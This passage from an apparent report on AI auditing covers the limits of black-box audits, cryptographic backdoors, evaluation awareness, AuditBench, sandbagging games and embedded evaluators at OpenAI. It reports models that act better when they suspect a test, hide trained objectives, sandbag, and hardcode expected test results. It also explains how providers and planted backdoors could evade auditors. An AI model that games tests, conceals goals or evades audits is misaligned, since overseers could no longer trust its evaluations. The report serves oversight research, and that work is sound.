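The provider can also answer truthfully during the audit and switch models afterwards. The manipulation-proof estimates of Yan and Zhang guard against this, on the assumption that the new model must repeat the old answers to the auditor's questions. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that adaptive search gives no advantage here if the provider's class of models can fit any pattern of answers. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. The possible values of the gap after the switch then cover a range of width

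$$2 - (a_1 + a_0).$$

In this formula, the width of the range doesn't depend on the answers or on why the auditor chose each question. If the auditor has queried 30% of each group, the range is 1.4 wide, out of a maximum of 2. Narrowing it to 0.1 requires querying 95% of each group. In experiments with real data, flexible models such as decision trees left the auditor with much wider ranges than linear models did, except when the dataset was so small that linear models could fit it too. Large language models are even more flexible than decision trees.

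This result assumes the worst case, in which the provider changes every answer the auditor didn't check. It doesn't make adaptive search worse at finding failures in the current model, but it does mean that an audit by queries alone cannot bind the provider to anything beyond the answers it gave.

Auditors also can't learn from queries how the provider arrived at the model. A developer could train many equally accurate models and submit the one that does best on the auditor's test. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) notes that even an auditor with the training data and code could miss this cherry-picking, because the developer can choose not to disclose its search for the model. It would help if developers registered the search in advance.

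### Hiding the audit

A provider can't tailor its answers to questions it doesn't recognise as an auditor's. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 protocol hides the real questions among many others:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves a random sample of the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which one.

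The auditor also includes questions they already know the answers ordinary users get to, so they can detect a provider that changes any of those answers. In the lender's case, suppose the auditor hides 400 applications in a set of 2,000 and the approval rates are around 50%. The gap in the sample now varies by chance, so the lender has to bring the gap in the full set well below 0.10 to be reasonably sure of passing. By the normal approximation, the lender needs to change about 84 answers to have a 95% chance of passing.

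| Audit | Answers the lender has to fake | Chance that 50 known answers expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 visible applications | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 22% |
| 400 hidden among 2,000 | About 84 of 2,000 (4.2%) | 88% |

In Godinot and colleagues' calculations for three real datasets, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very small on a set of social media posts in which the smallest group made up only 8%. Their formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, so a clever provider might need fewer. The protocol also suits a fixed set of questions better than an adaptive search, because an adaptive search writes new questions in response to earlier answers, and the provider can't have answered those in advance.

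A simpler approach is for the auditor to query the service as an ordinary customer. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit because this might have changed how the services behaved. If the auditor also has an official channel, they can send the same questions through both and apply an equality test to the answers. Adaptive search makes it harder to pass as a customer because its long runs of similar questions look nothing like a customer's. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that if the auditor sends every question at once, the provider sees the whole audit before it has to answer, and the auditor can't adapt.

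### A model that recognises a test

Even if the provider is honest, the model may behave differently because the conversation looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. When a test and a real conversation were paired at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability 83% of the time. A simple human baseline reached 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

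There is evidence that some models recognise tests without being asked and behave differently as a result, which a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily do. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of the company's automated audit transcripts, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues altered the reasoning of OpenAI models to make them more or less convinced that they were being tested. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they believed they were being tested. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the belief themselves.

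The effect on a rate claim is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Suppose the model recognises a share $a$ of the auditor's questions and never fails on those, but fails at its usual rate on the rest. After $n$ clean random queries, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

With 3,000 queries, the bound is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them and 1 in 100 if it recognises 90%. The auditor usually can't measure $a$, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testing can also overstate the risk, because a model that takes an outlandish scenario for fiction may do something in a test that it would refuse to do in real use.

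Heavily optimised prompts are especially likely to look like tests. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an auditor's search produces prompt $x$, $p(x)$ the probability that a customer writes it, and $\pi$ the share of messages that come from auditors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prompt comes from an auditor is

$$\frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}.$$

If one message in 10,000 is a test, a prompt whose share of auditors' messages, $q(x)$, is 1,000 times its share of customers' messages, $p(x)$, has a 9% chance of being a test. At 100,000 times, the chance is 91%. A search that maximises a judge's score does nothing to keep $q(x)/p(x)$ low. The inverse, $p(x)/q(x)$, is the importance weight that corrects a failure rate for uneven sampling, so the prompts that count least towards the rate are also the most likely to reveal the auditor.

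Because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, auditors have reason to use realistic prompts, such as those in the second version of Petri or the real conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed at OpenAI. Realism makes a test harder to recognise, but an auditor can't confirm from the answers alone that the model didn't recognise it.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

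A backdoor is a fault that someone deliberately hides in a model and can trigger at will. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no realistic number of queries will reveal.

The construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The trainer adds a check to an ordinary classifier. If a few unimportant details of the input contain a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it answers normally. A corrupt supplier of a lending model could then get any applicant approved by changing the last digits of a few figures in the application.

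Let $C$ be the original classifier and $\hat C$ the one with the backdoor. The theorem is that no efficient algorithm that can query both will find an input with $C(x) \neq \hat C(x)$, except with negligible probability. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than the inverse of any such power. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, for the same reason as with the secret trigger phrase. If a valid signature is one particular 256-bit string, 3,000 random guesses succeed with probability about $10^{-74}$, and the security of the signature scheme rules out anything much better than guessing.

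The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which follows from the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It applies only to backdoors that a trainer builds this way, not to accidental training failures, which often produce signals that can guide a search. The proof doesn't rule out detection by someone who sees an input that triggers the backdoor, for instance in the provider's logs, or by an auditor who can inspect the model, since the model contains the signature check.

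Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction that stays hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. That result needs a stronger assumption, that certain problems involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. It applies to a fairly simple training method called random Fourier features, not to large language models.

Such a backdoor doesn't invalidate a rate claim about ordinary customers, since they practically never send a valid signature by chance, but it does invalidate an absence claim about all possible inputs. For images, randomised smoothing partly solves this problem, because its guarantee holds even if the underlying classifier has a backdoor. A trigger that changes 500 of an image's pixel values by one step each on the scale of 0 to 255 moves the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of only 0.09, well within the 0.38 that 100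 noisy copies can certify if they all get the same label. The guarantee protects customers only if the provider deploys the smoothed classifier.

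## Whether query access is enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, and most of their argument applies even if the provider is honest. In their view, an auditor who can't look inside the model will miss failures, get misleading explanations, attack the model less effectively and learn little about how to repair it. Cen and Alur want every auditor to have at least query access, with more only where a particular audit needs it. They also say that queries are not sufficient in every context, so they differ from Casper and colleagues mainly on what access an auditor should get by default.

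### What an auditor with only queries misses

There are far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues note that these guesses often miss jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and backdoors, and that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Having the weights doesn't automatically provide such a guarantee either.

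One example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's biases. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a chatbot doesn't slant its answers towards the user's politics. If the auditor can only query the model, they can only collect answers and look for a slant. Access to the weights also lets them train a small classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information on which to base a slant.

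This would be strong evidence, but an auditor will seldom get it. A capable model that has just read a user's statement of their politics almost certainly represents it somewhere. The classifier will then succeed whether or not the statement affects the answer. If the classifier fails, a better one might have succeeded, so the auditor faces the same problem as after an unsuccessful search for prompts.

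Explanations are a weak point of black-box audits. Chatbots' stated reasons tend not to match their actual reasoning, and methods that explain a decision from inputs and outputs can fail to identify its causes. But an auditor can ignore explanations and test the decisions themselves, as with the two loan applicants who differ only in age. Cen and Alur add that an auditor can definitively attribute to the system whatever a query reveals, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. For example, the law forbids biased lending decisions themselves, and a skewed training set may not lead to any.

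Casper and colleagues have a stronger case when they describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. Score-based attacks use queries to estimate gradients that an auditor with the weights can calculate directly. But a more efficient attack isn't always a stronger one. On one defended classifier, the black-box Square Attack found far more errors than a gradient attack with full access.

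Gradients also help less with language models, because text is discrete. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the best attacks on these models come from people. Attackers find others by running gradient searches on an open model and trying the results on the closed target, so outsiders can benefit from gradients without the target's weights. The better argument for white-box attacks is that they find different failures, often by producing unintelligible strings that no fluent prompt generator would write. These failures matter little for the retailer's ordinary customers, but a good deal if someone is deliberately attacking the chatbot.

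The last objection is that queries reveal a failure but not its cause. A developer can train the model on the failing examples, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. Newer models, for example, passed the published tests for withdrawn answers but failed EMBER's. However, queries alone were enough to discover that the weakness remained.

The purpose of an audit determines whether the auditor has to explain a failure. A car can fail a crash test without anyone identifying the weld that broke. But a court that wants to know whether the developer acted responsibly needs more than evidence of a failure, and according to Cen and Alur, black-box audits can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed best practice.

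### Why queries are still the minimum

Cen and Alur's case for queries is mostly practical. Queries expose no code or training data. The same test works on different models, still works after the developer changes its training method, and is cheap enough to repeat. The auditor can also test situations that haven't happened yet.

Queries to the finished product also test the model together with its filters and standing instructions, as customers use it, which inspecting the weights does not do. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not verify that the final configuration of its safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that this configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. To check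 that claim, the institute needed to query that configuration.

Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold determines how often the test is wrong.

Suppose the law allows the retailer's chatbot to give dangerous advice on at most 1 in 10,000 questions, and the auditor can send 3,000 random ones. If the law presumes that the chatbot complies, the auditor has to find more failures than chance would explain. At the highest permitted rate, the probability of two or more failures is

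$$1 - e^{-0.3}(1 + 0.3) \approx 0.037,$$

so two failures are enough to prove a violation at the usual 5% level. A chatbot that fails ten times as often as the law allows would produce at least two about 80% of the time.

If the law instead presumes that the chatbot is unsafe, the retailer has to rule out a violation rate above 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 queries with no violations. An auditor with 3,000 queries can therefore prove that the chatbot breaks the rule but not that it complies. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer must allow many more queries or accept other kinds of evidence.

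### Auditing games

Nobody knows which faults an audit of a real model has missed. To avoid this problem, researchers use auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

Anthropic held an auditing exercise in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded its answers, even at the user's expense, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send queries.

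The outcome favours deeper access, but one team's loss can't establish how often audits with only query access fail. The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. Training data can reveal things that would be very hard to establish by querying. Casper and colleagues give the example of images of child abuse that researchers found in widely used datasets.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that deliberately underperform on tests. These are hard to detect with queries alone, because a model that can't solve a task may give the same wrong answer as one that is failing on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Several methods that inspect a model's internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them after the auditing game, when they already knew which models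 were sandbagging. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. The game also included only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to produce a reliable detection rate.

### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

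The agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Three of the tools change how the target generates text. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of a reply. Text completion drops the chat format and gives the target raw text to continue.

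| Tools | Needs the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing varied prompts | No | 51.6–58.0% |
| Five internal tools, on average | Yes | About 35% |
| Honesty steering, one of those five | Yes | 22.3% |

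The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. The tools that used internals did about as well on average as chat alone, but honesty steering lowered that average, and the other four scored 38% to 39%. Honesty steering changes the model's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. The steered models' answers often included confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. Evidence obtained through a model's internals can therefore mislead an auditor too.

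One model opposed AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. On a version that had learned this from documents, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. With prefilling and varied prompts, it succeeded in 15.

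Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. With user sampling and varied prompts, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from other companies.

These results don't show that a customer's access is enough. User sampling and text completion work only if the auditor controls the format of the input, which isn't possible when the provider's interface turns every message into a chat turn. Without those tools, an auditor is closer to the 35.5% for chat alone. The comparison also left out training data, which the successful teams in Anthropic's game had.

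The success rates depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. On models trained on documents, text completion with varied prompts succeeded in more than 80% of audits, probably because raw text resembles those documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these a naturally misaligned model would more closely resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training.

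The agent also used some of its tools badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, but the agent asked that model only general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might gain more from internal access than these averages suggest.

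### Between queries and full access

Auditors can have more access than a customer without having a copy of the weights. Even token probabilities help: if the interface returns the probability of a text the auditor chooses, a single request can replace the hundreds of thousands of attempts it might take to see a very rare answer.

A model's raw reasoning can reveal why it gave an answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that access to it helped outside assessors identify sandbagging and scheming that they might otherwise have missed. But some of what a model computes never appears in its text. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model's activations indicated an unspoken suspicion of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while its text expressed one in only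 0.8%.

An auditor learns more from editing a model's reasoning than from reading it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that removing the passages in which OpenAI's o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%.

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples is sometimes enough to bring out a suppressed ability. An auditor can do this through an interface without seeing the weights, as customers could with GPT-3.5. But few outsiders have the infrastructure to run the most demanding tests of this kind. When OpenAI estimated how dangerous bad actors could make its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review its fine-tuning experiments rather than repeat them.

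Providers can also give auditors different versions of the model. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw reasoning. A version without safeguards partly addresses another complaint from Casper and colleagues, that black-box auditors can't study a model separately from its filters. Versions saved earlier in training can show when a behaviour first appeared, which may help to explain it.

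Casper and colleagues call the most generous arrangement "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any analysis on the model, including gradient-based analysis, but can't copy the weights. In a related proposal, the auditor gets full access to a mock version of the model and data, develops tests on it, and then submits them to run on the real version.

### Why developers limit access

If a model's weights leak, rivals can copy it and criminals can remove its safeguards. Withholding the weights doesn't fully prevent this, because someone may be able to reconstruct them from other data, such as the products of weights and activations. Training records and internal test results can also reveal trade secrets.

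OpenAI says it gives assessors access by default to models intended for release, and more access when an evaluation requires it. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an assessor who finds a fault in such a model needs permission to publish it.

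Other industries have found ways to give inspectors access to secrets. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites, and to financial auditors, who face legal penalties for misusing what they learn. They argue that similar rules could make an auditor no more likely to leak secrets than an employee. Employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. These precedents make a strong case for controlled access on the developer's premises but a weaker one for sending the weights to an outside laboratory.

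Confidentiality can also limit what the public learns from an audit. In its November 2026 report, METR used internal data to assess how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which it could not have done with any set of queries to Claude. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers must therefore rely more on METR's judgement than they would with a transcript that anyone can reproduce.

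Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep their test questions private. This may be harder for an auditor who works on the developer's premises and computers than for one who queries the service as an anonymous customer. Deeper access can therefore make it easier for a dishonest developer to prepare for the test.

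### The case for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company, ideally with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development and that checking a finished model could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release. Many also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which aren't part of the model.

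Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it. An auditor who can only query the model can make progress on one of them.

| Developer's claim | What an auditor needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records |
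| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | Queries, preferably with access to reasoning and activations |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of internal use |
| Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning | Raw reasoning and the monitoring system |

More efficient querying wouldn't change this table much. The first and third claims concern past events inside the company, and the model's current answers are at best indirect evidence of those events.

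### OpenAI's agreements and the dispute over them

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
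| Goodfire | The model's internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

METR has much more than query access. It can sample saved versions of the model and read training transcripts and monitoring records. Within the selected run, it can also set its own priorities and adjust its searches as it learns, so adaptive search remains useful to an auditor with this access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months.

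Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week visit. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive an unredacted report. Transluce accepts no payment and will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

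Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The objection is serious because an auditor can't request a record without knowing it exists.

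OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

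By early December, Apollo was complaining as well. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). With that scope, Apollo could perhaps support a claim about that part of the training, but not the general claim that OpenAI's training doesn't reward subversion. Apollo can at least publicly describe such limits and say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee.

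### What the rules require

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. For a developer's own evaluators, the code defines adequate access to include the model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities). Apollo wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it.

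Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require independent compliance audits from 2028 for companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also publish summaries of the audits. Checking compliance can mean examining a company's procedures as well as its models, and queries reveal little about those procedures.
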